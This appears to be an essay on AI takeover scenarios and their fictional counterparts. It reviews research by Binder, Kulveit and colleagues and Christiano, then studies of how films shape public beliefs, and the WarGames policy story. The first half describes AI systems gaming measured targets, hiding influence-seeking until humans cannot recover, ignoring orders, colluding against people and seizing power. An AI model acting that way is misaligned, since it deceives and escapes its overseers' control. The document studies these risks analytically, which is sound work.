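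*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated industry could grow, using American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. It applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it produces all its own inputs. The paper concludes that fully automated industry could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half of its output went to people instead of growth, it would double every 20 months. Investors would have a strong incentive to fund this growth, because a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

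The beginning would be slower. Binder expects electricity production to take about four years to double the first time, and robot production to take a few years to reach tens of millions. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the present output of around 17,000. The robots in *AI 2027* need not look human, but a million humanoids a month would be about 700 times present output. The scenario relies on superintelligent planners to convert existing factories at wartime speed, but even then its first year of robot production seems hard to achieve.

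Binder answers several other objections:

- Minerals could run short. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much higher costs would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out, and a switch to solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years.
- Some jobs may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.
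- Governments could forbid it. But a country that refused would watch its neighbours get richer and better armed, and Binder thinks that sooner or later one would say yes.

These replies are fairly strong arguments against the idea that nature would prevent an industrial explosion, but they are less informative about when one could start. Binder assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. His calculation also doesn't cover who would be in charge.

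### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has kept governments accountable. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every government in that position.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because none of the three can work without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent goes to workers. Most companies therefore have to produce things that people want and can afford. If AI systems do the work, people lose their wages and much of their say over what companies make. A government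 that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. In culture, beliefs that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs.

No AI system in this scenario has to want power or deceive anybody. A company whose managers check every decision loses customers to one that lets AI decide. Companies that profit from automation can then spend the money lobbying and advertising for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who resist the pressure to automate will lose their positions to people who don't.

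At first, everyone might get richer. Suppose that machines serving other machines make up 1 per cent of an economy and double every year, while the part that serves people doubles every 20 years. After ten years, people have about 40 per cent more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 99 per cent to 12. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when machine industries outbid people for the land, energy and food they need, and people can no longer afford them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. Samuel Butler made a similar comparison to animals in 1863, but he expected machines to treat people more kindly.

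*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) also rejects the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators. In Christiano's scenario, AI becomes better at lowering the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime, because it learns best when somebody can score the results. One way to lower that number is to suppress complaints. People notice and correct such abuses for a while, but then the systems become too complicated to correct without more automation, which also pursues measurable targets. People have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it has.

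Training may produce some systems that seek influence. They would be hard to spot, because they could gain influence by being useful. Christiano expects them to behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. That point might first come during a war or a major cyberattack. After that, they would gain less by cooperating, and one failure could set off others. Humans could also lose control without any visible breakdown. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that the automated system ignores it.

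His sudden ending depends on training producing systems like this, and he admits he doesn't know how often it would. Training improves a system little by little, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to scheme. *Gradual Disempowerment* avoids that doubt, but its own weak point is the claim that people would watch all this happen for years and never manage to stop it.

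### Films and scenarios side by side

| Story or scenario | What does the machine want? | How does it gain power? | How visible is it? | What use are people? | How does the world end up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator* films | To stay in operation | Nuclear missiles, then robot soldiers | Open war | Some work as slaves | Ruins, with a human resistance |
| *The Matrix* | Survival, then energy | War | Hidden from the prisoners | Fuel | People in pods under a black sky |
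| *Colossus* | Peace | Control of missiles | Announced to everyone | Subjects and builders | Orderly tyranny |
| "Autofac" | To keep people supplied | Ownership of the factories | Mostly open | Customers | A stripped planet, with factories spreading |
| Sable | Strange goals from training | Theft, a plague, then dependence on its cures | Hidden until the end | Maintenance, until robots can do it | Power plants and solar panels, with probes in space |
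| *AI 2027* | More research and influence | Advice, then robot industry, then biological weapons | Growth is public, motives are hidden | Builders and a source of permission | Data centres and laboratories |
| Christiano | High scores, and for some systems influence | Usefulness, perhaps followed by a breakdown | Visible but disputed | Customers and voters to manipulate | People have little or no say |
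| Kulveit and colleagues | No shared aim needed | Competition between companies and between states | In plain view | Less and less | Comfort without influence, or destitution |

The biggest difference between the famous films and the scenarios is the war. Skynet fights people for decades. Consensus-1 avoids a fight until it is sure to win, and most of its victims never learn there was anything to resist. Sable's plague is violent, but people think Sable is helping them through it. A capable machine would have little reason to start a war while people could still switch it off, and little need to start one once they couldn't.

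Motives also differ, though less than people often suppose. None of the four scenarios involves hatred or a love of ruling, but Skynet's wish to survive would fit any of them. The films differ most from the scenarios in showing people kept as prisoners, since in the scenarios people are useful only for a while. Consensus-1 does scan its victims' brains for possible study or revival, so it places some value on people as information.

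The fiction and the scenarios are most alike when they describe a planet covered in machinery. Sable and Consensus-1 both build one. Even Kulveit and colleagues, whose account has no villain, describe an economy that might devote almost everything to vast computing facilities running calculations of no interest to people. Sable relies partly on microscopic factories, which would face the limits on heat and energy that Freitas calculated, but *AI 2027* requires only ordinary industry that nobody stops.

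Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could turn the whole planet into factories. Agent-4's wish for ever more research has no natural stopping point, but critics such as Gallow and Thorstad would ask why training should produce such a wish. Christiano's scenario doesn't require total conversion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition could drive endless expansion even without an insatiable goal, since a company that is content with its size loses ground to one that keeps growing. A film that ends with a planet of factories therefore shows an outcome that some researchers consider possible, and it would be unfair to call it a film-maker's error.

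### Could rival machines or human institutions stop it?

Films usually pit humanity against one machine or one army of them. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of them with reasons to stop it. He also doubts that intelligence turns into power easily, because even a brilliant scientist has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, use simulations, and devote its first experiments to building faster laboratories. That would probably speed up research a lot, but it would not guarantee that a difficult new technology would arrive before anyone noticed.

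Yudkowsky and Soares think the rival agents would side with one another, since people wouldn't know how to align any of them. *AI 2027* suggests how such a pact could work without trust. The two sides design a successor bound by their agreement and install it on both sides' computers in stages. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own equipment that already obeys the agreement. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion, and that a few loyal systems could be enough to expose a plot. The AI Futures Project returned to this problem in January 2026 in a piece on superhuman AIs competing for control.

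Competition among AI systems makes it harder for one of them to seize power the way Sable does, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* competition is what drives people out of decisions. A policy of keeping many AI companies competing could therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second.

The argument for relying on human institutions is that they respond to problems. Kraus expects job losses, scams and accidents to alarm the public long before a superintelligence exists, and that alarm can lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus rightly says that establishing this would take a book of its own. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse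 but leave out feedback that slows the decline, such as protests, strikes or a change in what people think AI is for. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

The likelihood that people would resist is a good objection to any claim that the slide toward AI control is inevitable, but the scenarios don't ignore resistance altogether. Christiano imagines states that slow their use of AI and then fall behind economically and militarily. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but OpenBrain continues developing it. To stop the slide, people would have to restrain several countries at once, each of which could gain a great deal by continuing while the others stopped.

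Jedlička also leaves open the possibility that resistance would be violent. He argues that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could set off a major upheaval before any such system exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. The open conflict missing from most of the scenarios might then occur between groups of people who disagree about what to build.

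## Do films and novels about AI change what people believe?

Skynet fights people openly for three decades, but in most of the researchers' scenarios the public never sees a fight. Someone who learned about takeover mainly from films might therefore watch for the wrong signs. Critics of such films usually make a simpler complaint. Ed Finn, for example, argued in the *New York Times* that thinking about AI in terms of killer robots is dangerous because stories influence decisions about how AI systems should operate.

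Fiction could affect how much people fear AI, how likely they think a takeover is, or how they imagine it would happen. Most researchers have measured fear or, more often, support for AI. Very few have studied how people imagine a takeover would happen.

### Labels, pictures and a whole film

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using film imagery to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, two political scientists, tested this complaint by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published the results in 2018 and describe the study on Good Authority, a political science website. They tested whether the "killer robots" label changed people's views. Before asking about the weapons, they also asked half the participants which science-fiction films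 and series they had seen, so that fictional robots would be on their minds.

Neither the label nor the early film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the participants who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and they were more opposed still if the film questions came first. The order of the questions was assigned at random, so a reminder of films probably did strengthen these viewers' opposition, though results for small subgroups are more often due to chance. Because participants chose how much science fiction they watched, something else about these viewers could explain why they disliked the weapons.

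Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that people supported the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" just as much when she described it neutrally as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, not the name. Fiction might still matter to the campaigners, whom she interviewed for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*.

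Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures from films in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both statements. Participants saw either an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, two real personal robots, the film villains Skynet and Ultron, or no picture. They then answered questions measuring their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

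Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one, a small but significant difference. Neither figure differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read only the definition. The pictures, including one of a Terminator robot, had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered slightly in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text came with pictures of the speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening text came with pictures of Skynet and Ultron.

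That gap of about half a point exaggerates any effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With roughly 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would differ by about 0.3 points on average even if the texts and pictures had no effect. Still, they are the groups we would expect to be highest and lowest if films influence beliefs. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may need a text to know what to conclude from a film villain.

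A film lasts much longer than the few seconds it takes to look at a logo, and it has characters to care about. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed each of 56 students one of two full-length films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who meet the inventor of a time machine.

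Students who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they were asked again about two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. The estimated increase was 0.16 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds.

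Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots. Students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that such robots suited their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomized only which film each student saw, so the later steps are correlations. For example, students who already liked robots may have found it easier to say what robots were for.

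A single film can therefore shape how people picture a technology for at least two weeks, even if it barely changes whether they want the technology. The film Appel and colleagues studied featured a helpful robot, and they accept that a film presenting new technology as a dangerous result of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

### Cultivation, and the trouble with correlation

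The cultivation hypothesis is that long exposure to a kind of media shifts people's picture of the world towards what it shows. The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Crime is far more common on television than in real life, and they argued that heavy viewers come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. If it holds for science fiction, people who watch many films about hostile machines should gradually come to expect real ones to be hostile.

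The easiest way to test this is to ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI, and then see whether the answers go together. Unfortunately, they can go together even if films have no influence at all. Imagine a town with 500 technology enthusiasts and 500 other people:

| | Watch a lot of science fiction | Support AI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 enthusiasts | 60% | 70% |
| 500 others | 20% | 40% |

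Suppose that 70 per cent of enthusiasts and 40 per cent of others support AI, however many films they watch. The town's 400 heavy viewers are 300 enthusiasts and 100 others, so 210 + 40 = 250 of them support AI, or 62.5 per cent. Its 600 light viewers are 200 enthusiasts and 400 others, so 140 + 160 = 300 of them support it, or 50 per cent. A pollster might credit the films with the 12.5-point gap, but it arises because enthusiasts are more likely both to watch many films and to support AI. A taste for gloomy stories could produce a gap in the other direction.

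Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people of the same age, education and politics, but they can match people only on traits they have measured. They can also interview the same people twice and see whose views change. This rules out the possibility that a later opinion led people to choose the films, but an unmeasured trait could still make people more likely both to watch many of them and to change their minds.

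Experiments avoid the problem of taste, but almost everyone in them already knows about killer robots. Showing people one more picture of a Terminator is like showing them one more Coca-Cola advertisement. If it has no effect, researchers still learn little about the effect of decades of exposure. Ideally, they would compare people who grew up with takeover stories to similar people who had never heard one, but the second group would be hard to find.

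### What surveys find

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,205 people from the picture experiment again about six months later. People who followed technology news nearly every day had become more supportive of AI than people who seldom followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same 0-to-4 scale. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change.

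It did predict change in combination with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicts in the second interview:

| | Watches little or no science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about new technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

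Watching science fiction was associated with more favourable views of AI among people who followed the news, and less favourable views among people who discussed technology with friends and family. Brewer and colleagues point out that news coverage of AI in 2020 was mostly favourable. In a sample of 114 stories, 55 per cent presented AI as a means of progress and 33 per cent as a danger that might get out of hand. Such coverage may have led viewers to treat the menacing machines in fiction as exaggerations. In conversation, menacing machines may come up more often because they are more fun to talk about.

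Both explanations are guesses. The researchers had predicted the result for news but not the one for conversation, so the conversation result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people's later views, far less than their views of AI in the first interview did.

In the first interview, interviewers had also asked people what came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots came up in 554 of the 1,936 answers. Only 11 per cent of people mentioned science fiction, including 35 who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. A takeover or the end of the world came up in 56 answers, about 3 per cent. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as a danger.

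Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked more directly about takeover in a separate American survey from the same spring, published as *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They gave 1,222 people a list of things that AI might be able to do. About 19 per cent ticked "take over the world", compared with 51 per cent for replacing human jobs and 44 per cent for running surveillance on people. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

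Nader and colleagues report that people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to think AI could take over the world. In the published counts, 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic thought so (24 per cent), compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19 per cent). The researchers call the relationship significant, but if one compares only these two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

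Even a solid gap would be hard to interpret, because the belief may come before the judgement of the film. A person who already thinks a takeover is possible has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to think that AI could take jobs or run surveillance, subjects that are more common in the news than in adventure films.

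Evidence of a link with fear is better when researchers ask about particular characters. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, asked 433 people, mostly young and well educated, which of 25 fictional robots they remembered. People who knew more of the menacing robots, such as HAL 9000 and the machines of *The Matrix*, expected more strongly that real robots would become a threat. Each additional villain was associated with a rise of about 0.08 on a five-point scale. Knowing friendly robots such as WALL-E was not significantly associated with this expectation, and knowing villains was not linked to a more general unease about humanlike robots.

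The researchers' measures of people's experience with robots, real and fictional, together explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in how threatening people expected robots to be. Many of the questions also described situations from films, such as robots trying to free themselves from humans, so fans of such films might agree more readily because the idea was familiar. The study also does not show whether the fictional villains made people wary of robots or whether people who were already wary were more likely to remember them.

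In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate pictures. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to expect such programs to take jobs. This would make sense if science fiction makes the technology seem more powerful, or if people who like science fiction already tend to see it that way, since a powerful technology can both impress people and replace them.

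In their 2019 survey, *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative British sample about eight possible futures, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey is good evidence that the stories worry people who hear them. It is much weaker evidence that fiction caused the worry, because people can dislike the idea of being useless or dominated without having seen a film about it.

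There is therefore little evidence that films have made the general public afraid of AI. The surveys found only small differences between heavy and light viewers, with heavy viewers sometimes more afraid and sometimes less. If watching more of these films made people much more fearful, the differences should have been large and consistent. Still, no study can rule out the claim, since everyone has grown up with these stories.

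### Sixty students imagine the future

A person can think a story is nonsense and still be unable to imagine anything else. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed their interviews to separate what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject or worked in the IT industry. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. Elsewhere in the interview, they asked what the student thought would really happen.

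The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a civil war between humans and robots in which "everything is in flames, and you're running away", and added that it was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. For many, the first image was from *The Terminator*. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and left the interviewer to infer the rest, including one who, when asked for a distant negative future, said only "Like the Matrix!"

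The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would wash the dishes. The most common theme by far was that life would be easier. Their bad futures involved whole new social orders a century or two away, but the good ones tended to look like the present with more gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". Only a few students could name a film that helped them imagine something better.

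More than half of the students said a negative future was easier to talk about. Some who chose the positive future explained that they wanted it to happen, so Vicsek and Pinter suspect a few were describing their wishes rather than which future was easier to discuss.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. Students also picked up the plots from jokes and conversations. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. If this is common, surveys that count how many films a person has watched will miss much of fiction's reach, because people who haven't seen the films still know the stories.

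Hardly any of the students took the films as forecasts. Six thought science fiction completely unrealistic, two thought it highly realistic, and most of the rest thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. The students considered the worst futures unlikely and usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. Several said films are gloomy because they need conflict to attract an audience, an explanation similar to Bostrom's "good-story bias". A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

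Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that using real AI showed the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a program could already talk so fluently. Using it changed their hopes less than their worries, since many still found it hard to describe a good future.

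These interviews are strong evidence that films give people a shared set of images for talking about AI, but weaker evidence that films caused the imagination gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than happiness on any subject. To check this, the researchers could have asked the same students to describe a good and a bad future for a subject with few famous films, such as farming or pensions. If the gap were just as large there, science fiction would not be the main reason for it. The study also interviewed only a small number of students in one city, though the films they mentioned are known worldwide.

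Vicsek and Pinter worry about the political effects of the gap, because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to demand one. They recommend backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention contests for stories about good futures with AI. It is unknown whether either would help the wider public, and they accept that the results would have to spread well beyond the participants.

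### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Some critics of takeover stories worry mainly that the stories distract people from other problems. They argue that people can only worry about so much, so concern about machines destroying humanity leaves less for biased algorithms or lost jobs. Vicsek and Pinter have some sympathy with this view. The students in their study found remote disasters vivid and said less about nearer problems, especially in the earlier interviews.

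Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument directly. In three online experiments, they showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different portrayals of AI's risks. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. People also consistently put present threats, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ahead of existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

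With that many participants, the experiments would probably have detected even a modest loss of concern, so this is good evidence against the idea that a warning about extinction makes individuals care less about present harms. It doesn't settle whether the same thing happens in institutions. Extinction stories could still crowd other subjects off a newspaper's front page or out of a parliamentary committee's limited hours, even if no reader became less concerned about those subjects.

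Hoes and Gilardi also tested claims about risk, not films, and the two may affect beliefs differently. Unlike a warning, a film isn't a claim that something may really happen, but it has two hours, music and a hero to influence its audience.

People often treat the AI risks in science fiction and those in technical accounts as the same thing. When Hoes announced the results online, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called that wording obnoxious and inappropriate. The complaint has some force, because the phrase suggests that a risk is imaginary if a film has shown something like it. Vicsek and Pinter raise the possibility that the public may also dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. If so, takeover films could make people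 less worried about AI, whereas critics usually complain that they make people more worried. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest this might happen but can't show how often it does.

Warnings of extinction may also do little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between such warnings and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits the ranking that Hoes and Gilardi found. It also makes it less likely that decades of films about human extinction have been powerful propaganda against AI, though a message on a screen is again a poor substitute for a film.

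### Do people expect the takeover they have seen on screen?

None of these researchers tested whether fiction changes how people think a takeover would happen. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, which people could withhold for many reasons. Nader and colleagues asked whether AI could take over the world, but not how. Horstmann and Krämer came closest, since their questions about robots breaking free concern a motive, but their evidence is correlational. The claim that films mislead people about how a takeover would happen is plausible but almost completely untested.

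Films and novels about AI may change what people believe, because people pick up information from stories, including false information. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which readers of fiction took a general knowledge quiz and used incorrect information from the stories to answer it. Readers did this less when the story had a fantastic setting, so a film about robots from the future may mislead people less than a realistic thriller would. But most people know very little about how an AI system might gain power, so they are less able to check a film's claims about it than a false claim about a capital city.

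A film may influence what people look for even when they know it is fiction. A student who pictures a takeover as a robot war in the year 2150 could see a government hand one decision after another to AI systems and not connect this with a takeover. Even if robot armies are far off, the student might wrongly conclude that nothing relevant is happening now. Surveys that measure fear would not detect this mistake, because the student isn't afraid.

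But not all films about AI show a war, and people don't always repeat what films show. Another of the Budapest students feared that AI would do everything for us and people would sit at home with no purpose, "like in WALL-E". In that film, people have grown helpless on a spaceship where machines take care of them, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to Skynet. Nader and colleagues also ran discussion groups at the University of Texas at Austin, where they showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person rejected the films' version. They thought it much more likely that a system very clever in one way and very stupid in another would destroy the world by accident while "trying to optimize some product". This is more or less the paperclip maximiser, but students and staff at a university with a computer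 science department are more likely than most people to have heard of that idea elsewhere.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film about a robot war, a film about gradual dependence on machines, or a film without AI. Some weeks later, they could ask what goals an AI system would pursue if it took over, how it would gain power, and whether anyone would notice. They could also describe several news events, such as a ministry letting software set its budget, and ask which ones deserved attention. They would need nearly 400 people per film, about 14 times as many as Appel and colleagues had, for a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of people giving a particular answer.

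The film about gradual dependence would probably be the most informative. Most people already know the robot war story, so seeing it again might change nothing. Far fewer have seen a story in which machines gain control because people keep finding them useful. If viewers of that film began to notice handovers of control that the other groups ignored, that would be good evidence that stories affect what people expect a takeover to look like, and that people could learn to expect a different kind.

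## How have takeover stories entered policy and expert argument?

A story can affect policy without changing public opinion if it prompts one powerful person to ask a question. Stories also give people terms to use in arguments, such as "Skynet" and "killer robots", but these terms can discredit a concern by making it sound like a film plot. The best-documented case of a film prompting a question dates from 1983.

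### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military has recently given the computer control of its missiles because too many crews failed to launch in a drill. The computer can't tell the game from a real war and nearly launches the missiles to win.

Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters of *WarGames*, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls arranging a screening at Camp David through Nancy Reagan. The president watched the film there on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

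Four days later, at a White House meeting about arms talks, Reagan told the whole plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) writes in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

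Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had worried about this for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that skilled people could break into networked computers and steal secret files. Reagan's question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and a friend of Ware's. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He knew the agency was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to America.

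Ware had also advised the screenwriters. They doubted that anyone could reach the military's computer by telephone, but he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached the president through the film, after officials had neglected it for 16 years.

In September 1984, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It set up a steering group of senior officials and a committee to write security rules, and it gave the NSA's director much of the responsibility for carrying them out. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of every computer in the country, including private ones, but under the directive's text, officials were only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private owners. Representative Jack Brooks still objected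 to giving such a role to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and he got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

According to MEL Magazine, privacy concerns prevented the committee from forming. This looks wrong, because bodies working under the directive were issuing numbered policies by October 1986, including the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986).

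### How much did the film change?

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. The sequence of events is well documented, but it is harder to know what would have happened without the film.

An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA official's covering note dated 7 September 1983. The official described the draft as a rewrite of a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, and thought that adding computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. A working group had first met on 29 August, about 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The official didn't mention *WarGames*, though a short administrative note might well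 leave that out. The film may have caused the rewrite, or only helped to add computers to one that was coming anyway.

Other events also drew attention to computer crime. Congress had been studying it for about a decade, and that same summer the press reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In 1984, Congress passed the first federal law against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from *WarGames* at their hearings and treated the film as a realistic picture of the threat.

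The film may also have drawn attention to the wrong people. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report by the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials on hearings held the previous autumn, notes that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders. The subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from staff authorised to use the computers.

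*WarGames* prompted action on computer security, but there is little sign that it changed policy on machines with control of weapons, the part of its plot that most resembles a takeover story. The screenwriters wanted people to stay in control of nuclear weapons, and Lasker says a general at the real command centre praised them for it. But the new policy, NSDD-145, deals with secrecy and break-ins, and contains nothing about letting a computer launch missiles. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, denies that films shaped the president's nuclear policy and says Reagan had formed his views long before.

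David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it "the WarGames effect" when scientists help make a frightening film, hoping to win support for their cause. He thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space hitting the earth, made it easier to discuss that danger without people laughing. But astronomers can find and track asteroids, and Latham could find out within days whether outsiders could get into military computers. Experts would agree much less on the answer if a president watched a film about AI takeover and asked the same question today.

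### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons could raise the issue without referring to a film. In 2008, the roboticist Noel Sharkey told reporters that he could see no way for such weapons to distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. He then helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement does not mention science fiction.

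Established disarmament groups refused to help when the committee asked them. Charli Carpenter explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that the groups were afraid people would dismiss the issue as "science fiction" or accuse them of spreading Hollywood scares. The campaign began only in 2013, by Carpenter's count six years after scientists first raised the alarm. Films about killer robots may therefore have delayed the campaign, though people later accused it of exploiting those films.

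Once the groups did join, they decided they couldn't avoid the films, so they called themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to a character in *Game of Thrones* who turns an insult into armour. The name hardly affected public opinion in Carpenter's surveys, but campaigners told her its main purpose was to interest the media, as she reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. When the campaigners wrote for governments, they used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and argued from the laws of war.

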